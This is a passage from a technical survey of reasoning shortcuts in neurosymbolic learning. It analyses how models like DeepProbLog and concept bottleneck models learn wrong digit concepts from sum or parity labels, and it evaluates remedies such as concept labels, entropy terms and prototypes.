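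### Which shortcut a network learns

Training seems to favor shortcuts that merge many digits, even when every shortcut fits the labels equally well. The 35 shortcuts in MNAdd-EvenOdd use 6.1 values on average, which corresponds to a collapse of 0.39, the average expected if training chose among them at random. DeepProbLog's collapse is well above that, at 0.61. Occasional misreadings can't explain the difference, because they can only add to the number of values that a network appears to use, which lowers the measured collapse.

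One possible reason for the high collapse is that such shortcuts are close to where training starts. A network that reads every image as a 5 gets half of the training sums right. To reach the solution with only 3, 5 and 7, it has to change its reading of six digits by 2 each. That solution also gives the same value to digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, or 3 and 8. The experiments did not test this explanation.

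Marconato and colleagues also use visual similarity to explain the shortcut they often saw in the even digits. A 4 can look like a 9, which draws the network towards reading 4s as 9s. That reading belongs to the solution with a shift of 5, in which the network must also read 6s as 1s. A 6 doesn't look much like a 1, so one plausible confusion can force several implausible ones.

When nothing favors one solution over another, the choice seems random. In a smaller experiment by Bortolotti and colleagues, models predicted the XOR of four bits shown as images of zeros and ones, using a separate network for each position. Swapping 0 and 1 in two positions, or in all four, leaves every label unchanged. Over five seeds, DeepProbLog reached a label accuracy of 0.99 and a concept accuracy of 0.51. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that the models have no inherent preference for the intended solution.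 Six of the eight solutions swap exactly two positions and so get half of the bits right, which makes a score close to 0.5 the most common outcome for a single run as well.

### Training on all pairs

We need to know what similar models learn when no pairs are missing before we can attribute the wrong digits in these experiments to missing combinations. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, an August 2026 preprint, provides this control for sums and products. Its models use one small network for both images and learn from the result alone, with the same label probability as DeepProbLog. Each of the ten models, one per seed, trained on 6,000 random pairs with no restriction on the digits. The test had 2,000 new pairs, 20 for each of the 100 combinations.

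| Task | Both digits right | Wrong digits, right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19,353 | 0 | 647 |
| Product | 19,398 | 94 | 508 |

Each row covers 20,000 predictions from ten models tested on the same 2,000 pairs. The models read both digits correctly in about 97 percent of cases. For sums, no wrong reading produced the right result.

The preprint calls the 94 errors in the product task shortcuts because the digits are wrong but the label is right. In this report, a reasoning shortcut is a consistent remapping of concept values, so these errors are isolated misreadings. Neither the sum task nor the product task permits a reasoning shortcut on complete data, because a digit's sum or product with itself determines the digit. No model in this experiment consistently assigned the wrong value to a digit.

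By contrast, DeepProbLog's concept F1 on MNAdd-EvenOdd is only 0.06. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments differ in more than their training pairs. But in the MNAdd-Seq control, 99 percent of digits are right when the tasks cover nearly all combinations. Together, these results make it unlikely that learning digits from sums is too hard for these networks.

### Why the remaining errors involve zero

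All 94 errors occurred in pairs with a product of 0. In 66 of them, the network recognized the zero but read the other digit as a different non-zero digit, for example reading 0 × 1 as 0 × 3. In another 26, it misread the non-zero digit as a second zero. In the last two, both digits were zeros and the network misread one.

Such errors are easy to make when the product is 0, because a single misreading can leave it unchanged. In contrast, 2 × 3 stays 6 only if the network makes two matching errors, for example by reading the pair as 1 × 6. To test how much of the pattern this explains, the study simulated independent errors based on how often each model confused each digit with every other. In the simulation, 99.9 percent of the errors that preserved the label also fell on products of 0.

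The trained models still made more of these errors than the simulation predicted, 9.4 per seed compared with 6.2, and the excess appeared in all ten seeds. A likely reason lies in the label probability:

$$P(\text{product} = 0) = 1 - (1 - p_1(0))(1 - p_2(0))$$

Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.99 probability of being a zero. The label's probability is then 0.99 if the second image's probability of being a zero is 0, and 0.995 if it is 0.5. Training therefore does little to correct the second reading. The preprint favors this explanation but notes that its comparison shows only that the simulation is inadequate, not what causes the excess.

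The study also changed the multiplication rule so that 7 took the role of zero. All the errors of this kind, only 33 in total, then occurred on pairs with a 7. Where the errors occurred therefore depended on the rule rather than on the shape of the digit 0.

These errors stay rare because a digit that occurs next to a zero also occurs next to other digits. In random pairs, 90 percent of a digit's partners are not zero, and those pairs constrain its value. Restricting the support can remove those pairs, as in the small product task described earlier, where the digit 2 occurs only with 0.

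### Symmetry, architecture and optimization

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* uses these results to separate three influences on the errors. Symmetry concerns which combinations can replace one another without changing the label. Architecture limits which wrong readings a network can produce. Optimization, meaning the course of training, determines which of the possible errors occur.

The symmetry analysis takes the pairs that share a result and determines which can be turned into one another by renaming the digits in a way that keeps the whole group intact. For the sum 2, exchanging 0 and 2 turns 0 + 2 into 2 + 0. No renaming applied to both images can turn either pair into 1 + 1, because it would have to give 0 and 2 the same name. The analysis flags the 13 results across the two tasks whose pairs are divided in this way. Twelve of them produced no label-preserving errors in 12,000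 predictions. All 94 such errors occurred on the remaining result, the product 0. This kind of symmetry analysis can identify where errors might occur, but it doesn't predict how often they will.

Repeating the experiment with a separate network for each position, to test the role of architecture, barely changed the results. The product task had 101 label-preserving errors, again all where the product was 0. The sum task had one, in which a model read 2 + 7 as 7 + 2.

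Architecture can still matter. With all 100 pairs in training, the labels determine every digit even when a separate network reads each image. If one network added 1 to every digit and the other subtracted 1, the sums would stay the same, but the first network would have to read a 9 as a 10, which is not a digit. Both versions of the experiment therefore had only the intended solution. A network that reads the images jointly has many other solutions, and most joint models in the disentanglement experiment described earlier learned one of them.

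A symmetric rule can also lead to wrong concepts when no combination is missing. A further experiment in the study used the CLE4EVR rule that two objects must match in color, shape and material. The models received noisy vectors representing these properties instead of images, and the only supervision was a yes-or-no label. On 30,000 test inputs with matching objects, they made 20,223 errors that left the label unchanged. The noise contributed to these errors, but the rule also could not have corrected a model that consistently swapped names, since two red objects still match if the model classifies both as blue.

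## When the rule from concepts to labels is learned too

In DeepProbLog, the clause for addition treats the network output called "4" as the number 4, so the rule ties the outputs to digit values. A concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels learns the concepts and the rule together from the task labels alone, so its concept outputs start out without meaning. Bortolotti and colleagues analyzed this case in 2025. Some readings that would be wrong under a given rule become harmless, but many more wrong solutions fit the training data.

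### Concepts without names

One of their bottleneck models learned digit addition from all 100 pairs. In its learned addition table, output 0 plus itself gives 8, output 1 plus itself gives 6, and output 0 plus output 1 gives 7. Output 0 therefore stands for the digit 4 and output 1 for the digit 3. The model has shuffled the names of all ten digits, but its table is shuffled in the same way, so the sums are correct. To read the concepts, a user needs only a list that translates each output into a digit.

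The order of the concepts can change too. Marconato and colleagues point out that a predictor for addition might use the outputs meant for the left digit to report the right one. That is a shortcut if the programmer has fixed which digit each output represents, but if the model learns its own rule, a translation can undo this difference too.

Bortolotti and colleagues say that a model has the intended semantics if it differs from the true solution only in these two ways. Let β* be the true rule, β the learned rule and α the concept remapping. The definition requires a reordering π of the concepts and a one-to-one renaming ψ of each concept's values such that

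$$\alpha(g) = (\psi \circ P_\pi)(g), \qquad \beta(c) = (\beta^* \circ P_\pi^{-1} \circ \psi^{-1})(c)$$

Here P_π puts the concepts in the order given by π. In the first equation, each learned concept corresponds to exactly one true concept. In the second, the learned rule undoes the renaming and reordering, then applies the true rule. Together, the equations give β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every combination, including those that never occurred in training.

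A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair (α, β) that fits the training labels perfectly but lacks the intended semantics. The concepts alone can be wrong, as in an ordinary reasoning shortcut. The rule alone can also be wrong for some combinations, or both can be wrong.

MNIST-EvenOdd shows how little a model has to learn if it can choose its own rule. With the rule of addition given, every solution for its 16 training pairs uses at least three digit values. With a learned rule, two are enough. Let the network output A for 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, and B for 3, 4, 8 and 9. The rule then needs only three entries:

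| Concepts | Label | Training pairs, in either order |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 6 | 0 + 6, 1 + 5 |
| A and B | 10 | 2 + 8, 4 + 6, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 |
| B and B | 12 | 4 + 8, 3 + 9 |

This model gets every training sum right and all 84 unseen ones wrong. The fixed-rule shortcuts get between 10 and 40 percent of the unseen sums right, because they still add the values they assign to the digits.

### Counting pairs of concepts and rules

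The count of deterministic joint shortcuts extends the earlier formula by a second unknown. It runs over all pairs of a remapping and a rule, and then subtracts the pairs that have the intended semantics:

$$\sum_{(\alpha, \beta)} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)} \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \Big\} - C[\mathcal{G}]$$

If concept i has |G_i| possible values, they can be renamed in |G_i|! ways, and concepts with the same number of values can be swapped. C[𝒢] is the product of the numbers of ways to do each. For two digits that can be renamed independently, it is 2 × 10! × 10!, or about 2.6 × 10¹³. If one network processes both images, the digits share a renaming and C[𝒢] is only 2 × 10!. When the rule is fixed, the formula subtracts only the identity and gives the ordinary number of reasoning shortcuts.

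Bortolotti and colleagues extended the counting program countrss to cover joint shortcuts and applied it to MNIST-SumParity. In this task the label records only whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. The counts below are for complete data and small sets of digits, and the larger ones are approximate:

| Digits | Shortcuts, rule given | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused rule entries |
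|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 0 to 3 | 63 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 127 |
| 0 to 5 | 2,980 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
| 0 to 7 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

(The paper gives the range as 0 to N, but its figures match N digit values, from 0 to N − 1.)

The first row is small enough to check by hand. With the parity rule given, a shared network can keep the parity of every digit in four ways or flip it in two. Allowing the two digits to swap places doubles the count to 12 solutions, 11 of which are shortcuts. With a learned rule, the network can assign values in any way that gives even and odd digits different values. Six functions give each digit its own value, and these have the intended semantics. Six others merge 0 and 2. These use only two values, so they need only four of the nine entries in the rule table, and the other five can hold either label. That gives 6 × 2⁵ = 192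 pairs of function and rule table, or 384 if the digits can also swap places.

Most of the models counted in the third column are therefore duplicates that differ only in entries they never use. The last column leaves these duplicates out, so it better reflects how many different things a model can learn. By that count, learning the rule roughly doubles the number of shortcuts for the digits 0 to 3 and multiplies it by 16 for the digits 0 to 7.

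### When both parts can be identified

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if the count is zero, every model with maximum likelihood has the intended semantics. The theorem keeps the two earlier assumptions, that the input determines the concepts and that the rule is deterministic. It also requires the inference layer to satisfy a condition called extremality, which applies when a model divides its probability between two concept combinations for which the layer predicts different labels. The layer's confidence in its top label must then be lower than its top-label confidence for at least one of the two combinations alone.

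Layers based on probabilistic logic meet this condition. The linear layer of a bottleneck model meets it only for some weights. It always does if, for each combination, one label's weight is far above the rest and the rest are closer together. In a bottleneck model trained on addition, 95 percent of the relevant pairs of combinations met the condition, and the other pairs missed it by at most 0.0014.

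For digit addition with all 100 pairs, the count is zero if one network reads each image separately. The network cannot give two different digits the same value, because pairing each digit with itself gives different sums. Once every digit has its own value, the training labels determine every entry in the addition table.

Restricted support removes this guarantee, at least when the rule can be any table. If a model has perfect concepts and one entry of its rule is changed for a combination missing from training, it still fits every training label but no longer has the intended semantics. A single missing combination is therefore enough to make the count positive. A known rule requires much less support, since the eight pairs of MNIST-EvenOdd plus 0 + 1 determine all ten digits. The guarantee can return only if the designer limits the rules the model can learn, for instance to those that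 ignore the order of the digits.

### MNIST-SumParity without the (even, odd) pairs

The restricted version of MNIST-SumParity contains every pair of two even digits, every pair of two odd digits, and every pair with an odd digit first and an even one second. Only the 25 pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one are missing. A model can fit these data by reducing each digit to its parity, 0 or 1, and subtracting the second from the first:

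| Pair | Parities | Difference | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (even, even) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (odd, odd) | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (odd, even) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (even, odd), unseen | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

The model is right on all 75 training combinations and wrong on all 25 unseen ones. A classifier with only the labels 0 and 1 cannot output −1, but it can implement the same solution with the rule "the label is 1 if the difference is above one half".

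In that version, the wrong rule is simpler in the sense that a weighted sum of the two parities with a single threshold is enough to label the three kinds of training pairs correctly. The full task is XOR, so no weighted sum with one threshold gives the right label for all four kinds.

The two errors in this solution have different causes. The parity rule allows the model to merge digits. Even a model trained on all 100 pairs could use just two concept values and still predict every label correctly. The missing pairs allow the model to learn subtraction. If the parity rule were given and one network read both images, leaving out the (even, odd) pairs would not harm label predictions, since the rule gives the same answer in either order and the training data includes the reversed pairs.

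Reading every digit perfectly would not be enough here either, because 25 entries in the rule table have no training example. These entries can be filled in 2²⁵ (about 34 million) ways, and only one is right.

### All even pairs with a learned rule

If the rule of addition is given, training on all 25 pairs of even digits fixes the values of those digits. When the network must also learn the rule, the same training fixes the values only up to a renaming. For example, the network could read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and learn a rule that doubles the sum. It would then read the digits in 4 + 6 as 2 and 3, and still get the correct answer, 2 × (2 + 3) = 10.

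By the letter of the program, the network misreads four of the five digits. But the renaming is one-to-one, and the rule reverses it exactly:

$$\psi(g) = g/2, \qquad \beta(c_1, c_2) = 2(c_1 + c_2) = \psi^{-1}(c_1) + \psi^{-1}(c_2)$$

If the task contains only even digits, this model has the intended semantics. Other renamings work equally well, but merging two even digits does not, because a model that gave 2 and 4 the same value would have to give 2 + 2 and 4 + 4 the same sum.

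Whether the model still has the intended semantics in a task with all ten digits depends on what it does with the odd ones, which the training data leave open. Three ways of continuing show the range:

- The network gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 the unused values 5 to 9, and the rule translates these back correctly before adding. All ten digits then have their own values and every sum is right, so the model has the intended semantics.
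- The network gives the odd digits the same unused values, but the rule goes on doubling the sum. It reads 0 + 1 as 0 and 5 and answers 10. The concepts are right up to renaming and the rule is wrong, which makes this a joint shortcut.
- The network halves the odd digits and rounds down, so that 1 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 1. Each odd digit now shares a value with an even one. The sum is too low by 1 for every odd digit in the pair, so all 75 unseen combinations come out wrong.

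A model would need a lot of luck to arrive at the first continuation, because no training example rewards it. But as with a known rule, errors on digits that never occurred in training come from missing data. On the digits it has seen, a model that halves and doubles has learned what can be learned from the labels.

A test that compares output names with digit values would not detect this, and would give the model a concept accuracy of 20 percent on the even digits. Evaluators therefore have to find the best translation first. Bortolotti and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching between learned and true values with the highest total correlation. They then compute concept F1 as usual. To score the rule, they translate the true concepts into the model's own values, feed them to the learned inference layer and compare its answers with the correct labels.

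### What the models learned on complete data

Their experiments compare DeepProbLog, which is given the rule, with five models that learn it. All of them read each digit image separately with the same network, and none received concept labels in the main comparison. The bottleneck model has a weight for each combination of two digit values, because a plain linear layer cannot express these rules. Deep Symbolic Learning fills in a truth table and reasons with fuzzy logic, and a variant uses probabilistic logic instead. An ensemble based on BEARS combines one learned rule with several concept extractors. Self-explaining neural networks compute new weights for every input and must also reconstruct the image from their concepts.

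Digit addition served as the control, with 42,000 training examples covering all 100 pairs. The parity task had as many examples and, in this first comparison, also covered all pairs. The F1 scores are averages over five seeds:

| Model | Addition: labels | Addition: concepts | Addition: rule | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: rule | Parity: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
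| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | given | 0.99 | 0.43 | given | 0.36 |
| Bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Probabilistic variant | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| BEARS-based ensemble | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

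On addition, where no joint shortcut exists, most models recovered both the digits and the rule. On parity they predicted the labels about as well, but no model had a concept score above 0.5.

On the parity task, Deep Symbolic Learning and its probabilistic variant get the same scores as a network that outputs one value for all even digits and another for all odd ones. Such a network uses two of ten values, so its collapse is 0.80. After the best translation of values into digits, two digits count as correctly named, each with a precision of one fifth, which gives a macro F1 of 0.07. Bortolotti and colleagues see this as simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on simpler functions than the true ones. The scores support that reading, since both models were free to give the ten digits different values.

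The rule scores on parity are less informative. If a model uses two values, training updates only four of the 100 entries in its table, but the evaluation tests all 100 combinations. Because the other 96 entries are untrained, one would expect a score near 0.5 even if the four trained entries are right.

An extra experiment on addition shows why the theorem needs its third condition. The bottleneck model in the table includes a small term that encourages the use of all concept values. Without that term, its label score stayed at 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37, although addition has no deterministic joint shortcut. The network probably passed on information through intermediate probabilities. Two digits can have the same most probable value but differ in how probable it is, and a layer without extremality can use this difference.

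Results are similar on Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes with two to four objects, which a logical rule sorts into three classes. All three models tested scored 0.99 on labels but only 0.19 to 0.25 on concepts. The two learned rules scored only 0.01. Limited coverage must be part of the reason, because the scenes allow almost 86 million combinations and training had 6,000 images. On the dashcam data of BDD-OIA, the bottleneck model scored 0.62 on labels and 0.43 on concepts. The paper counts this as the same trend, but a model that fits the labels so poorly does not meet the paper's definition of a joint shortcut.

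### Results without the (even, odd) pairs

For the restricted version of the parity task, the researchers trained the bottleneck model with and without two kinds of supervision. Concept supervision provides labels for the digits. Knowledge supervision trains the inference layer to predict the right label from the true digit values.

| Concept supervision | Knowledge supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, unseen pairs | Rule F1, unseen pairs |
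|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Without help, the model classified almost every unseen sum as even, as the subtraction rule predicts. An arbitrary rule would have been right on some of these pairs, so a score of 0.01 over five seeds indicates a systematic bias. The (even, odd) pairs all have odd sums, while two thirds of the training combinations have even sums, which may also have made the model more likely to predict even.

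Results from other models show that the missing pairs affected the rule more than the concepts. On the restricted task, Deep Symbolic Learning had a collapse of 0.80 and a concept F1 of 0.07, the same as on complete data. DeepProbLog, which was given the parity rule, had a concept score of 0.59, somewhat higher than on complete data.

Labeling every digit was not enough, as expected with 2²⁵ possible tables. The score of 0.40 probably means that the model got only about a quarter of the unseen pairs right, fewer than by guessing, because the paper seems to have weighted each class's F1 by the class's frequency. All the correct answers belong to one class, so an ordinary macro F1 could not exceed 0.5 after a single error, yet the last row reports 0.97.

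The second row is harder to explain. A model that assigns each image a definite value and has fully learned the parity rule cannot be right on (odd, even) pairs and wrong on (even, odd) ones. Either the layer had not learned the supplied rule for all combinations, or the model again used intermediate probabilities, but the paper does not establish which.

Only full supervision of both parts led to good predictions on the unseen pairs. This success is modest because knowledge supervision can supply the entries that the training pairs leave out. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from the rule score of 0.69 that even this model lacks the intended semantics. But the score has a standard deviation of 0.27, and a model that reads the digits accurately and predicts 97 percent of the labels correctly should have a good rule for them. The low score may be partly due to the translation step.

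### Remedies that did not carry over

The researchers also tried several common remedies on the bottleneck model, using the complete version of the parity task and Clevr. They kept only the models with the best label scores on validation data, so poor training does not explain the results.

Concept supervision improved every measure as the researchers labeled more digits, two at a time. Knowledge supervision did not help by itself, because even a perfect parity rule leaves 2 × 5¹⁰ (about 19.5 million) ways for a shared network to read the ten digits. On Clevr, they could supervise at most 500 randomly chosen combinations, and the rule did not generalize from these to the rest.

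Three further remedies need no labels. Reconstruction requires a decoder to rebuild the image from the concepts and some style variables. Entropy maximization rewards the model for using all concept values equally often, and contrastive learning rewards it for giving distorted copies of an image the same concepts. None of them improved the concept or rule scores, alone or in combination, though contrastive learning reduced collapse.

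On the complete parity task, the 100 training combinations determine the whole rule table, up to a harmless renaming of the values, if every digit has its own value. Preventing collapse should in theory ensure that each digit does, but low collapse means only that the model uses many values, which it may divide by handwriting instead of by digit. The self-explaining network used nearly all ten values and still had a concept F1 of 0.49. Reconstruction does not ensure separate values for each digit either, because the decoder can take the digit's identity from the style variables.

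Even if a remedy made the model distinguish all the digits, restricted data would not determine the rule for the missing combinations, so the rule needs a further constraint. Bortolotti and colleagues list constraints on the inference layer as future work. They also cite a proof by Goyal and colleagues (2025) that a variant of the bottleneck model with a sparsity penalty, which favors solutions with few active parts, can recover the intended concepts from labels.

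## What makes models learn the intended concepts

When a model already has the rule of addition, a remedy for restricted support only has to determine which digit each image shows. Training on more sums, labelling some of the images, or adding an assumption about how good concepts behave can all do this. But a remedy that rules out every wrong interpretation of the images in theory can still fail in training, and several that researchers have tested do.

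### More combinations

In MNIST-EvenOdd, adding just the pair 0 + 1 would remove all 35 shortcuts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* tests this kind of remedy on MNIST-Half, with 10,000 training examples and ten runs per system. Case 1 has the original pairs 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Case 2 adds 0 + 2. Cases 3 and 4 each add one more pair to Case 2 (0 + 3 or 0 + 4), and Case 5 adds both.

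Case 2 should already be enough for a network that reads each image separately. The pair 0 + 0 forces it to read a 0 correctly, 0 + 2 then does the same for the 2, and the 3 and the 4 follow from the pairs they share with the 2. These are the percentages of digits that each system read correctly:

| System | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, rules written out | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
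| NeurASP, compact rules | 41.0 | 41.1 | 91.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepStochLog | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

NeurASP connects a neural network to answer set programming. DeepStochLog is related to DeepProbLog and uses grammars. The matrix method, proposed in the study, turns logical rules into matrix operations.

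In Case 1, NeurASP and the matrix method score the same as a shortcut would. Every shortcut in MNIST-Half reads 0 and 1 correctly and misreads 2, 3 and 4, so its accuracy is 41 percent, the share of 0s and 1s among the MNIST test images of these five digits. In Case 5, both systems read more than 99 percent of digits correctly. The study gives no results for unseen sums, but a network with that digit accuracy should get about 98 percent of them right.

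The matrix method improves more slowly than the equations would lead us to expect. If each run ended with either a shortcut's score or a nearly perfect one, about half the runs found the intended digits in Case 2. The other runs must have gotten some training sums wrong, because no shortcut fits all the sums any more. Their problem would then be optimization rather than ambiguity, though more pairs can still help.

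The scores of the last four systems in the table don't support the study's claim that these systems struggle to escape the shortcuts they start with. An exact fit to the training sums requires correct 0s and 1s, so no reasoning shortcut can score below 41 percent. A network that reads every image as a 0 gets 19.1 percent, and the score of 0.2 percent is even lower. Marconato and colleagues also trained DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half for their work on BEARS, where it predicted at least 90 percent of labels and about 43 percent of concepts correctly. A shortcut would be expected to produce this result on their familiar pairs, in which 6 of every 14 digits are a 0 or a 1. The score of 0.2 percent therefore looks like a failure of training or evaluation in this setup.

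The two versions of NeurASP differ only in how they state the rule, yet in Case 2 one scores 97.4 percent and the other 41.1. The written-out rules list digit pairs for each sum. In the study's printed example for the matrix method, a sum of 5 requires a 2 and a 3, while ordinary addition would also allow a 1 and a 4. Such a rule practically labels the digits. This can't fully explain the gap, though, because such a rule would also have excluded every shortcut in Case 1, where both systems scored 41 percent.

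An additional rule is also useless if a network can satisfy it without learning anything. In another experiment from the same study, the training data had labels for every digit except 6, and a rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never reading an upside-down image as a 9. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the Semantic Loss avoided reading 94 to 100 percent of these images as 9s and recognized none of the 6s. The matrix method recognized 92 percent of the 6s and DeepStochLog 98 percent, so a method's success with one kind of constraint is little evidence that it will succeed with another.

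### Labels for two digits

In MNIST-EvenOdd, labels for the digits 4 and 9 are enough in principle for a model to learn the intended concepts, because labeling 4 sets the even digits' shift s to zero and labeling 9 sets the odd digits' shift u to zero.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* tested such labels in 2023, together with the entropy and reconstruction terms, which need no labels and discourage a network from giving several digits the same value. At best, these terms reduce the 36 solutions to two, the intended one and one that swaps all the even and odd values. They cannot distinguish the two, because the swapped solution uses all ten values just as evenly and a decoder can rebuild a 4 from the value 9 as easily as from the value 4.

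*Right for the Right Reasons* repeated these tests, labeling every 4 and 9 in the training data. The table compares the solutions that each remedy leaves in theory with the concept F1 that the models reached:

| Remedy | Solutions left in theory | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 2 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
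| Reconstruction and entropy | 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Labels and reconstruction | 1 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Labels and entropy | 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 1 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

With labels alone, DeepProbLog classified only about 1 percent of digits correctly. The labeled digits make up a quarter of the digits in the training pairs, so the network did not learn the labels it was given. It also got a quarter of the sums wrong. The network failed to fit the data, and the argument about s and u applies only to models that do.

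DeepProbLog failed differently with the entropy term. It predicted 99 percent of sums correctly, but its concept F1 was 0.01 and its collapse 0.70. These scores match the two shortcuts that use only three different digit values, so the network seems to have learned one of them, although the entropy term should penalize them most. The term probably had too little weight. Logic Tensor Networks used a weight ten times as large, and their collapse dropped to 0.08, but they still got 23 percent of the sums wrong.

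With labels and entropy together, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks learned nearly perfect concepts. The paper credits the combination of all three remedies, but reconstruction, the third, added almost nothing in its results. The Semantic Loss still failed, with a concept F1 of 0.31 even though 99 percent of sums were correct. It only penalizes violations of the rule, so the model can predict the correct sum even when its predicted digits don't add up to it. Predicting a 4 correctly then doesn't force the model to predict a 6 correctly.

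Labeling every 4 and 9 in a large data set is expensive. COOL, a method from the 2023 continual-learning study, used concept labels for only about 1 percent of the examples. It also stores the model's concept predictions for earlier tasks and trains the model to keep reproducing them. Replaying only the old labels doesn't protect the concepts, because a model can drift from the right digits to a shortcut and still get every stored sum right. In the study, COOL kept performing well on tasks where the other strategies failed.

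### Separate processing of objects

In MNIST-EvenOdd, processing the two images separately rules out most wrong solutions but still leaves the 35 shortcuts. In Kand-Logic, separate processing helps even less by itself, because the rule only compares colors and shapes, regardless of their names. *Right for the Right Reasons* reports a concept F1 of 0.26 for a DeepProbLog model that processes each object separately, and 0.25 when color and shape also have separate networks. Separate processing does help when some labels are available. After pretraining on labeled examples, the first version reached 0.58 and the second 0.91. Separate processing prevents a model from mixing up color with shape or one object with another, and the model can then learn the names from the labels.

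### One labeled image per digit

Even if two labels are enough in principle, ten may not be enough in practice, because a neural network can memorize the ten labeled images and assign arbitrary concepts to the thousands of unlabeled ones. Prototype methods are meant to prevent this by classifying each image by its similarity to the labeled ones.

*Right for the Right Reasons* trains a network f that maps every image to a vector. The prototype m_c of a digit c is the average vector of its labeled images, or a single vector if there is only one. The probability that an image x shows the digit c depends on its distance from each prototype:

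$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x) - m_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert f(x) - m_{c'} \rVert^2)}$$

Training alternates between the labeled images, which should lie close to their own prototype, and the sums, which are used as before. To satisfy 4 + 6 = 10 by classifying the two images as 9 and 1, the network would have to place most 4s nearer to the labeled 9 than to the labeled 4, even though they look more like the 4.

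The paper attributes the method's success to the way a training step moves an image's vector. Its derivation shows that each digit influences the step in proportion to the probability the digit already has. This can't be the decisive difference, because training steps in an ordinary linear classifier have the same property. The prototype network is itself a linear classifier with one weight vector per digit, since the term that depends only on the image cancels when we expand the squared distance. It differs from an ordinary one in that its weight vectors come from labeled images and change whenever the network does.

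To find out whether the labels alone would have been enough, the researchers gave the same ten images to ordinary networks. They enlarged this set with more than 150 rotated, shifted and distorted copies, which the prototype models in the last row did without. The scores are concept F1 on MNIST-EvenOdd over ten seeds:

| Use of the ten labeled images | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
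|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.05 ± 0.04 |
| Labels while training on sums | 0.15 ± 0.07 | 0.45 ± 0.27 | 0.37 ± 0.35 |
| Pretraining | 0.55 ± 0.28 | 0.42 ± 0.28 | 0.39 ± 0.25 |
| Pretraining, then labels while training | 0.81 ± 0.26 | 0.71 ± 0.29 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Pretraining again before every epoch | 0.81 ± 0.33 | 0.94 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.26 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |

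Prototypes score best in every column and vary little from run to run, but much of the improvement comes from the labels and from when training uses them. Repeated pretraining brings the Semantic Loss baseline to 0.94. The large standard deviations of the other baselines suggest that some runs learned the intended digits and others learned a shortcut.

The paper also proves that labeling one image per digit can leave as few shortcuts as labeling every image. The proof assumes that all images of a digit lie closest to the same prototype and that different digits have different prototypes. In MNIST-EvenOdd, this assumption excludes 34 of the 35 shortcuts, and one labeled image excludes the last, the exchange. The theorem therefore explains why prototypes should work if the images form clean clusters, but forming those clusters is a large part of what training has to achieve.

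These results are for familiar pairs. Although the paper describes its test pairs as out-of-distribution, its DeepProbLog baseline got 87 percent of sums right with only 8 percent of digits right, which no shortcut can do on unseen pairs. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* provides the missing test, using pairs of an even and an odd digit. It reports these percentages over ten seeds:

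| Method | Digits right | Unseen sums right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft grounding, no labeled images | 27.3 ± 11.5 | 5.1 ± 4.7 |
| Soft grounding, several candidates | 26.6 ± 10.6 | 4.0 ± 4.8 |
| Prototypes with Semantic Loss | 85.4 ± 17.2 | 73.8 ± 29.8 |
| Soft-PNet | 96.4 ± 6.3 | 93.0 ± 12.2 |

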